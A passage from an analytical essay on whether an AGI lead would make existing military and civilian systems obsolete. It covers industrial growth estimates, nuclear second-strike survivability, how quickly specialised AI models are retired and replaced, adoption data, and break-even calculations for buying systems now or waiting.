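Anything that workshops can't make has to wait for a factory to be built or converted. Denain and Rivière find that the fastest new factories in China take six to nine months, and Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight. Similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more, although converting an existing car plant in the United States can take only six to ten months. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible.

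These estimates assume that people do the work in factories. If robots could build more robots and more factories, industry might grow much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tries to calculate how fast. He uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how quickly the whole system could copy itself without human workers.

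Binder calculates that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows slowly partly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. More factories are of little use without people to work in them, but robot workers would remove that limit. Even if people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months by his calculation.

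Davidson and MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, go further. *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases. First AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. The paper discusses a case for doubling times of one week and the limits natural resources would set. Some living things copy themselves that fast, so weekly doubling is physically possible, but it would need a kind of manufacturing that nobody has yet. The Shanghai plant took eight months just to start trial production.

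The military effect of a head start depends on the doubling time:

leader's output / rival's output = 2^(lead / doubling time)

In Binder's example, output doubles every year, so a two-year lead gives four times the rival's output. At that rate, a seven-month lead gives only 1.5 times. If output doubled every week, a ten-week lead would give about a thousand times. The lead that matters is in factories, and whoever reached AGI first may not hold it. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one.

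The weakest step in Binder's argument may be his answer to people who doubt that robots can do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the last one. That works for a task most people can learn quickly, but not for certifying warheads.

Even if he is right about the growth rate, production would grow slowly at first. The world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more, so he expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. A government would therefore fight any war in those first years mostly with weapons it already had.

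The calculation also assumes no new technology, so its automated factories would make more of today's shells, drones and missiles. An army facing four times as many of these weapons could lose badly, even though its own equipment would be no worse than the enemy's. Existing designs would still be worth producing in huge numbers.

### Second-strike forces

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest case for the strong claim, because a state with nuclear weapons can be far weaker than its rival and still be too dangerous to conquer. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population (7 percent of America's), but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a lead in AGI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, the leading state can't completely dominate a nuclear rival, however good its other weapons become.

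Deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explain how states protect this ability. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies only on submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that move around to avoid being found.

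Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways to undermine a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the command network used to order their launch, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. AI might help with each.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A missile submarine is hard to find because the ocean is enormous and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the water distorts it and adds a lot of background noise. Submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

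AI could combine many weak signals to find a submarine. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge sonar with magnetic sensors, which detect a steel hull, and satellite radar, which might pick up a submarine's faint surface wake. Underwater drones could patrol continuously and fill the gaps. But searching even part of the ocean would take a huge number of drones. Most have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away, and some would have to operate in waters where the enemy can destroy them.

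The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. If the open ocean did become transparent, Fearon suggests in a footnote to his essay, submarines could move to lakes that enemy submarines couldn't reach, such as Superior for the United States and Baikal for Russia.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine, and small chances of failure add up, as they do in a cyberattack on many systems at once. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. By Winter-Levy's figure, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one.

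Nobody could test such a system properly. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand tries, its owner would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Fearon argues that a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and he can't see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

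Countries have held temporary advantages before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The United States still never had a safe first strike, because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

Missile trucks are easier to see than submarines, but they keep moving and can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. A missile takes about 24 minutes to fly between continents. In that time a truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres, so it could be anywhere its roads lead within an area of about 800 square kilometres. An attacker who read a satellite image perfectly would still have to follow the truck during the flight and redirect the warhead, or cover the area with many warheads. Firing from closer would shorten the delay.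 AI might help an attacker a lot here, since it can check far more images than people can. Mobile launchers are probably more vulnerable to it than submarines.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception more than detection and could act as a "fog of war machine". His view is plausible because decoys that fool cameras are usually cheaper than the systems needed to see through them, but nobody has tested it between two states with advanced AI.

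### Missile defence and command networks

A perfect missile shield would end nuclear deterrence even if the submarines stayed hidden. But a defence that stops 95 of 100 warheads still lets five through, which could destroy five cities. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the defence has to deal with 1,000 objects instead of 100. Some newer missiles also change course unpredictably.

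Interceptors have to go through the whole chain from design to production. Building thousands of them would take a country years, and its rivals would probably notice. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead very long distances underwater. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country ahead of time.

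Attacks on command networks are the fastest of the three because they could consist entirely of software. Separating the system from the internet makes these attacks harder, as it does for other military networks. The defender can also print random codes on paper, so that sender and receiver can recognise a genuine order even if an intruder has read every computer. Fearon argues that an attack would disable a command network only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

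A state can also prepare for the loss of its whole command network. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling its captain what to do if the government no longer exists, and a cyberattack on London cannot change those instructions once the submarine is at sea.

### How quickly a defender could respond

For the most part, these arguments depend on the defender having time to adapt, which a fast takeoff might not allow. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could let a country disarm a nuclear rival without suffering devastating retaliation. Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff could change her conclusion, and Winter-Levy doesn't rule out short periods in which one side can find most of the other's forces.

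Slow production also works against the defender. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, and it is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. Generous and colleagues write that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If an AGI found a real weakness in a country's current nuclear force, that country couldn't replace the force in time.

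However, the defender has some much faster options, such as sending more submarines to sea, spreading out its bombers, putting out decoys and disconnecting more of its computers. Most of these take days or months and need no new weapon. The attacker would probably need new ocean sensors or interceptors, so its preparations would usually take longer than the defender's first response. The dangerous case is an attack that needs only software, against a defender that doesn't know it is behind.

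Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many ways to retaliate that don't share the same flaws, including weapons that the United States has developed but never deployed. They admit this could set off a destabilising arms race.

Fear of AGI could weaken deterrence before AGI itself did. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), by the same two analysts who spoke to 80,000 Hours, warns that states that think AI can attack their command systems may require fewer steps to launch a counterattack. That would protect the second strike but make an accidental war more likely. Similarly, Horowitz (2026) concludes that the more confident a nuclear state is that its forces would survive, the less likely it seems to be to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

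Even a secure second strike protects only what a state would risk nuclear war for, such as its survival. Fearon expects that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might still take disputed territory of marginal importance from a nuclear rival, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. He compares this with Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally would have to rely on its conventional forces. Those forces would keep their value at least until an enemy had built and fielded something that could defeat them.

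## What happens to civilian AI systems when a better model arrives

A bank's or hospital's AI has no enemy trying to defeat it, so it stays in use until its owner replaces it or its supplier withdraws it. When that happens depends only partly on how good the newest model is.

### General models against specialised ones

Anyone who buys a specialised system risks seeing a general model overtake it, as happened very quickly in finance. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained partly on its own archive of financial documents. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. That summer, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's published results and with small models, each trained for a single task. The table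 gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Answering chains of questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of these four tasks, although OpenAI hadn't built it for finance. The small models did best on two, but they were fragile. The one that found names scored 83 percent after training on similar agreements but only 17 percent after training on general text. A narrow model can stay competitive as long as the work stays the same. BloombergGPT was in a worse position because it was less capable than GPT-4 and less specialised than the small models.

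OpenAI has dropped its specialised coding model twice. It shut down the first Codex in 2023 in favour of general models, then revived the name in May 2025 for a model based on o3, as The Decoder recounts. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Romain Huet confirmed in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 would have no separate coding version, because the company had merged its coding and general lines in GPT-5.4. Programmers kept the Codex software through which they use the model, and OpenAI is still developing it.

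In medicine the results conflict. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general model, and two specialised tools for treatment plans for 20 invented patients. The specialised tools were OpenEvidence, an American product that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and Prof. Valmed, the first product based on a language model to win European certification as a class IIb medical device. Seven German breast cancer specialists ranked the plans without knowing which system wrote each one, and put ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 rankings. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT averaged between 4.2 and 4.4 on every criterion, while both specialised tools averaged below 3 on all of them.

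*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 American doctors compared answers to 620 questions that other doctors had asked OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five criteria. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points.

An obvious weakness of this second study is that OpenEvidence ran the survey. Only about 1 percent of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation, and the questions came from people who had already chosen its product. On a separate set of health questions, its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points. Still, the doctors didn't know which system's answers they were reading, and OpenEvidence also won among those who had no account with it.

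Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. In the German study, ChatGPT's plans averaged 927 words, more than twice the length of either rival's. In the American one, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons and came last. Feng and colleagues also found that every system scored well on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. But length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

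A third study, from researchers at NYU Langone, put general models ahead of OpenEvidence and a rival tool. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, which they denied. In the same article, Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model, so for him neither has made the other obsolete. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, thinks there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health, so a hospital can't yet tell which one is better for patients.

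### What keeps specialised systems in service

Prof. Valmed did far worse than ChatGPT in the German test, but its certificate lets doctors use it directly in clinical decisions and enter patients' data. The public version of ChatGPT had no such approval. Freudenberg and colleagues warn that certification doesn't prove a system gives better advice. They are right, because regulators check safety, documentation and risk management but don't rank products. But a hospital has to choose from the systems it may legally use. Certification also obliges the manufacturer to monitor the device after selling it. A hospital that replaced the device with an uncertified model would have to do more of that monitoring itself, and would probably take on more of the liability.

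Speed is another reason to keep using the specialised tools. ChatGPT took an average of 159 seconds per patient, Prof. Valmed 35 and OpenEvidence 9. In a meeting that discusses 20 patients in a row, doctors would wait 53 minutes for ChatGPT and 3 for OpenEvidence, though a doctor preparing the evening before wouldn't mind the delay. The specialised tools also cite guidelines and papers that a doctor can check. The German raters couldn't give them credit for this, because the researchers had removed all citations to hide which system produced each answer.

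Most certified medical AI isn't a chatbot. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,357 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Freudenberg and colleagues cite a study of more than 460,000 mammograms in Germany's national screening programme, in which radiologists working with AI detected cancer at a rate 17.6 percent higher than those without it. A general model that scored very well on an X-ray benchmark would still lack evidence on that scale.

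DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold would be hard for a general model to replace because it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories measured over decades, and reading text about proteins is no substitute for those measurements. A general model can run AlphaFold when somebody asks for a structure, as a biologist would. Better general models may therefore make AlphaFold more useful for a while. An AGI might eventually train a better predictor, but the result would probably be another specialised system.

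The control systems in cars and aircraft are the hardest to replace. Anti-lock brakes have to react within a small fraction of a second, every time, on a cheap chip that works without an internet connection. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly three billion hours without such a failure, which is decades of flying for all the world's airliners. Manufacturers therefore have to show that the design and code are sound, and nobody has a comparable way to check a large language model. An AGI could write better conventional control software, but it would need the same approval as code written by people.

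Speed and cost are the most likely of these protections to erode, because suppliers keep making models faster and cheaper. Certification can protect an approved product for much longer, but it does so whether or not the product is good.

### Changing the model and changing the work

Many products that look specialised have a general model inside. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of them, Doctorina, which talks to patients and suggests diagnoses. Its developers built it around existing language models and added components for clinical reasoning, communication and follow-up. A better general model could improve a product like this without replacing it.

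A better model could also make the added components pointless. In one evaluation that the Doctorina paper cites, clinical agent systems were only modestly more accurate than plain language models, but used more than ten times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). If a new model closes that gap by itself, customers have little reason to pay for the added components. The specialised companies most at risk are probably those that add only instructions and a menu to someone else's model. Companies with certificates, private data or a place in the hospital's record system are better protected.

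A programmer can change the model behind an interface in a few minutes, because the model's name is often a single setting. Making sure the product still works takes longer. *Gemini migration guide*, a post on Google's developer forum, tells customers that before putting a new model into service, they should repeat their evaluations on it, test whether it can handle their traffic, and rewrite their prompts or retrain the model if quality has dropped. A new model can be better on average and still break a product, for example by formatting dates in a way the billing software can't read.

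People may also have to change how they work to get the full benefit of a better model. Suppose a hospital has a system that drafts discharge letters for doctors to check, and a new model is so reliable that a doctor needs to read only one letter in ten. To save that time, the hospital has to decide who picks the letters to read, who is responsible for the rest, and what the doctors do with the hours saved. It may also have to renegotiate with its insurer and its staff. If it changes only the model, it gets slightly better letters, but doctors spend just as long checking them.

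The cost of testing and retraining can lead owners to skip models. If a hospital spends $60,000 on a switch that saves it $10,000 a month, it has to use the new model for at least six months to recover the cost. If better models arrive every three months, it should skip at least every other one. Faster progress in AI can therefore leave an organisation further behind the newest model even when it makes sensible decisions about upgrading.

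### Retired models

Customers can't skip new models forever, because suppliers eventually withdraw the old ones. OpenAI withdraws models from its ChatGPT app and from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, at different times. The dates below come from OpenAI (2026), OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, The Decoder and *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

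| Model | Left ChatGPT | In the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | Stayed available |
| GPT-5 (version of August 2025) | 13 February 2026 | Shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | Stayed available |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026, after 30 days' notice | Already withdrawn |
| o3 | 26 August 2026, after 90 days' notice | Stayed available |

GPT-5 lasted six months in ChatGPT for most users and will have lasted 16 months in the API. The difference makes sense because companies have to retest their products before switching models, while a person can start using a new one immediately. OpenAI recommends that API customers switch to GPT-5.5. According to endoflife.date, a website that tracks software support, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so the recommended replacement has already been superseded.

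Even ordinary users don't always want the newest model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying customers said they needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model for some purposes. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and university customers can also turn on certain older models for a limited period while they adapt.

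Retiring a model comes closer than anything else in civilian AI to making a system worthless at once, because every product that still depends on the model stops working on the shutdown date. The supplier may retire it because a better rival exists, but the customer's own system could still have been worth using. Advance notice makes this tolerable. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down one of its image models on 1 December, which gave customers six months, and it named two replacements.

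Six months is short for a regulated product, though. If a manufacturer needs a year to validate a medical device built on a model that the supplier keeps for 16 months, it can sell the device for four months before it must start again with another model. To avoid this, it can choose to stay with an older model, either by negotiating a longer commitment from the supplier or by running an open model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off.

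Google has been slower to remove a specialised service that its general models overtook. In May 2025 Google Cloud deprecated its Healthcare Natural Language API, which extracts medical information from text, and suggested that customers use Gemini instead. More than a year later it still hadn't set a shutdown date. The company had closed another healthcare service two years after deprecating it. We can tell from these dates only how long customers could keep using the old service, and Google doesn't publish how many did.

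### Adoption compared with capability

If better models quickly displaced existing ways of working, business surveys should show it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, based on the same Census Bureau question. Over those eight months, the best models gained about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

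If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 percent in early 2031. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. If the odds that a firm uses AI kept growing at the recent rate, half of firms would use it by late 2029. Two survey results can't determine a curve, so neither date is a forecast. The measure also counts a bakery that writes adverts with ChatGPT the same as a bank that has rebuilt its call centre.

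McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Companies may need more time to profit from agents, or they may have to pass the savings on to customers because their competitors have the same agents. In the second case, AI could be changing the work a lot without changing the share of firms that report an effect on profit.

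The gap between how much more work people do with AI and how much more they deliver is clearest in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI is strongest in programming, where adopting it requires little more than installing a program. If most of the extra activity is held up before release even there, medicine and transport will probably take longer to deliver more.

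An opinion piece from Observer gives a retail example of how much an AI system's results depend on where it is deployed. Walmart tried letting people buy its goods inside ChatGPT, with disappointing results, then did better with Sparky, an assistant in its own app. About half the app's users have tried Sparky, and their average orders are 35 percent larger than other users'. Some of that difference must come from who uses Sparky, since people with long shopping lists have more reason to ask for help. The piece also claims that today's AI has produced only 10 to 15 percent of its eventual effect, but it gives no calculation.

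### Whether AGI would speed up its own adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case for expecting all this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint paper, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Diffusion starts with individuals who build simple apps and ends when people and organisations have adapted to what the technology allows. He stresses the "big gap between models and products" and says that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

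They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. A laboratory can produce a much better model in a few months, but this does little to speed up the last stage, in which people change their habits, rules and organisations. Electricity is the usual precedent. Many factories first used it to replace their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. A company that puts a new model behind an old interface is doing much the same as those early factories.

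*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes the word "normal" more than the word "slow". It argues that AI's effects can arrive gradually, at least at first, and still differ in kind from those of any earlier technology. This is a fair point about AI's eventual importance, but it doesn't support the claim of sudden obsolescence, because a slow transformation gives owners time to replace their systems in the ordinary way.

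A stronger reply is that AI could organise its own adoption, a possibility Scott Alexander allows for when he discusses the diffusion gap. An AGI could read a company's old code, write the connections to its databases, run the tests, draft the application to the regulator and train the staff, all at the same time and for thousands of companies. Much of the cost of switching today is skilled labour of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases can't refute this, because in all of them people did the adapting, such as redesigning factories around electric motors.

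Other parts of adoption aren't skilled labour. German women have a screening mammogram every two years, so finding out how many cancers a new system missed takes about two years, however capable it is. An AGI could avoid some of this wait by reading stored images of women whose later health is already known, but that wouldn't test how radiologists behave when they work with it. Existing contracts can also delay a switch, and a hospital board that has to answer for mistakes may want to watch a system for a year regardless of the system's own test results.

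New companies could avoid many of these delays. A new bank built around AGI has no old workflows to change, and if it is much cheaper, customers can leave older banks before those banks adapt. The older banks' systems would then become obsolete without anyone having replaced them. This is probably the fastest way for civilian AI systems to become obsolete, and it works best where customers can switch easily and new companies don't need a licence. Banking and medicine both require licences, which helps explain why incumbents in those fields can adapt slowly.

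Current adoption figures can't settle the argument, because both sides expect slow adoption of AI that still needs people to install it. A better test would be to measure how long comparable organisations take to go from choosing a system to relying on it, and to repeat the measurement for each new generation of agents. If AI can do the work of adoption, that time should fall sharply as agents improve, and software releases should start to catch up with coding activity. If programming comes to take only days while approval, contracts and retraining take as long as before, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about what determines the speed of adoption. A company with many branches could test this now by letting agents handle the switch in a randomly chosen half of them and timing both halves.

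## Whether to field present systems or wait

An army that expects AGI to make its drones worthless in two years might stop buying drones. It might instead spend the money on trying to reach AGI first, or keep buying drones but insist on ones it can upgrade. People use the obsolescence claim to argue for all three policies, though it supports some much better than others.

The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project" to the worry that the first country to reach AGI may gain a permanent advantage. Private investors are already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into American AI, so cancelling a drone order would add very little to the race and leave the army short of drones, even if money spent on today's forces looks wasted when coming second is worth nothing. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say*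 (2025) reports the opposite worry from two analysts, who think Washington's fascination with superintelligence distracts it from practical uses of AI while China steadily adopts them.

People can expect AGI soon and still favor fielding present systems now. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, says AGI may be only three years away and would overturn most of the assumptions that military planners rely on. Yet he wants the Defense Department to field AI much faster, in months rather than years.

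### Danzig's objection to waiting

The best-known objection to waiting comes from Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He thinks defence officials excuse their slowness by telling themselves that AGI will change everything. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive like the Messiah and displace whatever exists. AI advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and it can already attack and repair software. A country that repairs its software first gains a brief advantage, which a department would miss by waiting for AGI.

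Danzig saw similar reasoning in the 1990s, when he was pushing the military to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, told them this was a fantasy.

The comparison is a little unfair to people who expect AGI, because serious forecasters give it a real chance of arriving within a decade. Danzig argues more convincingly that a department can't start using AGI well on the day it arrives. It needs its own experts and close relationships with AI companies, which take years to build and stay useful when the models change. Private companies that fail to adapt go bankrupt and others take their place, but a country has no competing navy to replace one that fails to adapt.

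His co-host Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, had more often seen the opposite mistake. Officials would agree that AI was a big deal, then predict only that it would speed up one process by 30 percent within 18 months. Collins also asked how a department with limited staff should divide its effort between automating today's work and preparing for far more capable systems. Danzig agreed that officials think too narrowly but still wanted more emphasis on the present. His view is reasonable as a general rule, but it isn't specific enough to help a department choose which systems to buy.

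### The return on a system that may become obsolete

Suppose a system costs 100 and yields 25 at the start of each year for up to ten years. Each year there is a probability p that it becomes obsolete before the next payment. Then

expected return = 25 × (1 − (1 − p)^10) / p

| Yearly risk of obsolescence | Expected return | Gain or loss after the cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | +150 |
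| 10% | 163 | +63 |
| 23% | about 100 | about 0 |
| 30% | 81 | −19 |

The system breaks even at a risk of about 23 percent a year. At that risk, it has less than a one in ten chance of lasting until its tenth payment, so buying a system can be right even if the buyer expects it to be short-lived.

How quickly the system pays for itself matters more than how long it could last. This one takes four payments to recover its cost. If it yielded 100 immediately, no later risk could make it a bad purchase. For the same reason, an army at war can sensibly buy cheap drones that jamming may defeat within weeks. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Danzig advised the Pentagon to build more for the short term, because its need for predictions will always exceed its ability to make them.

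### From an AGI date to a yearly risk

A timeline for AGI doesn't give the value of p, because AGI could arrive without displacing this particular system. As a first approximation,

yearly risk = chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it would displace this system

If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, a 50% chance of arrival within n years implies a yearly chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/n). The table combines three timelines with two illustrative chances of displacement. The six-year timeline is close to Metaculus's July median for a general AI system, and the 30-year timeline is close to the overall date implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

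| Even odds of AGI within | Chance of arrival each year | Yearly risk if AGI has a 20% chance of displacing the system | Yearly risk if the chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 6% | 23% |
| 6 years | 11% | 2% | 9% |
| 30 years | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |

Only the shortest timeline combined with the higher chance of displacement reaches the break-even point. An 80 percent chance of displacement might be right for a program that drafts office reports, but the chance for an artillery shell is probably far below 20 percent.

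The multiplication slightly overstates the risk from AGI, because it assumes that a system that survives AGI's arrival faces the same risk again the next year. If AGI either displaces the system on arrival or never does, the expected return in the worst case rises from about 99 to 116. But the buyer also has to add risks that don't depend on AGI, such as an enemy's countermeasure or a better model that isn't AGI.

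The multiplication also assumes that AGI would displace this system immediately. New American weapons take far longer than four years on average. If a rival needed even four years to turn AGI into something that defeats this system, the system would have returned its full cost by then, even if AGI arrived tomorrow.

### What the sum leaves out

Money received later is usually worth less than money received now. Discounting future yields by 5 percent a year lowers the break-even risk from 23 to about 19 percent.

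Losses from going without a system in the meantime can matter much more. Suppose the yield of 25 covers only routine use, and the system would also stop an attack that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cost 1,000. Preventing it is worth another 20 a year, which raises the yield to 45 and the break-even risk to about 45 percent. Nobody knows the chance of such an attack precisely, so two planners who agree about AGI can still disagree about whether to buy.

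An obsolete system may also have parts worth keeping. If the owner can recover 30 from its vehicles, radios or data connections, a purchase with a 30 percent yearly risk of obsolescence yields a gain of about 10 instead of a loss of 19.

Upgrades can help even more. Suppose a version with replaceable software costs 120 instead of 100, and the owner pays 20 to install a better model each time one displaces the software, which keeps the yield at 25 a year. At a 30 percent yearly risk, the owner expects 2.7 upgrades over the ten years, which cost 54. The gain is 250 − 54 − 120 = 76, compared with a loss of 19 for the version that can't be upgraded. With no risk of obsolescence, the upgradeable version gains 20 less, but it becomes the better purchase once the risk exceeds about 2 percent a year. Upgrading works only if the software is what has become obsolete, so it wouldn't help a ship whose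 hull has become too easy to find.

Using a system also builds skills and generates data. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, argues that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster, has operational data and connects them to command systems.

But the Pentagon may be learning less from use than it could. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that it often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights. In 2024 tests, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The department has since used Maven in a war with Iran, but it has no independent way to measure whether that gap has closed. When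 GAO, the congressional auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### The best case for waiting

A purchase with a positive expected return may still be worth delaying. If the buyer waits a year, it loses that year's yield of 25, but it avoids paying 100 for a system that turns out to be obsolete by the end of the year. Waiting therefore pays if

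100 × p > 25

This means a risk above 25 percent in the coming year alone. A forecast that AGI will probably arrive within ten years is no reason to delay, but a good chance of a decisive event within months could be.

Ordinary progress makes a stronger case for waiting than AGI does. If next year's version will do the same job for 80 instead of 100, waiting is worthwhile once the risk of obsolescence in the coming year is above about 6 percent. This doesn't justify waiting forever, because each further 20 percent fall in price saves less money, while each year without the system still costs 25. In the second year, the risk must be above 14 percent to justify another delay.

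Few people openly defend waiting for AGI, but these calculations support postponing some purchases. The best purchases to postpone are expensive, take many years to pay for themselves and can't be upgraded, and the buyer must be able to manage without them for a while. In 2011, Danzig recommended that the Pentagon work faster and "delay some decisions". Working faster allows delay, because a department that can build something in two years doesn't have to decide ten years ahead what it will need.

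There is also a good case for waiting until somebody has tested a system. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry recount that the batteries ran largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust them, and argue that testing helps adoption because troops avoid systems they don't trust. The delay should last weeks or months, and it ends with a test result rather than the arrival of AGI.

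### What the Pentagon is doing

The American plan is to field AI now and replace the models quickly. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for his department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). The strategy doesn't mention AGI. It requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and to make this a primary criterion when buying models. In Hegseth's words, the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

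Hegseth also ordered managers who buy AI to insist on modular designs, with documented connections that let another company replace a component without the main contractor's help. This is the upgradeable purchase from the earlier calculation. The approach assumes that a model will be outdated within months but the rest of the system will last. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

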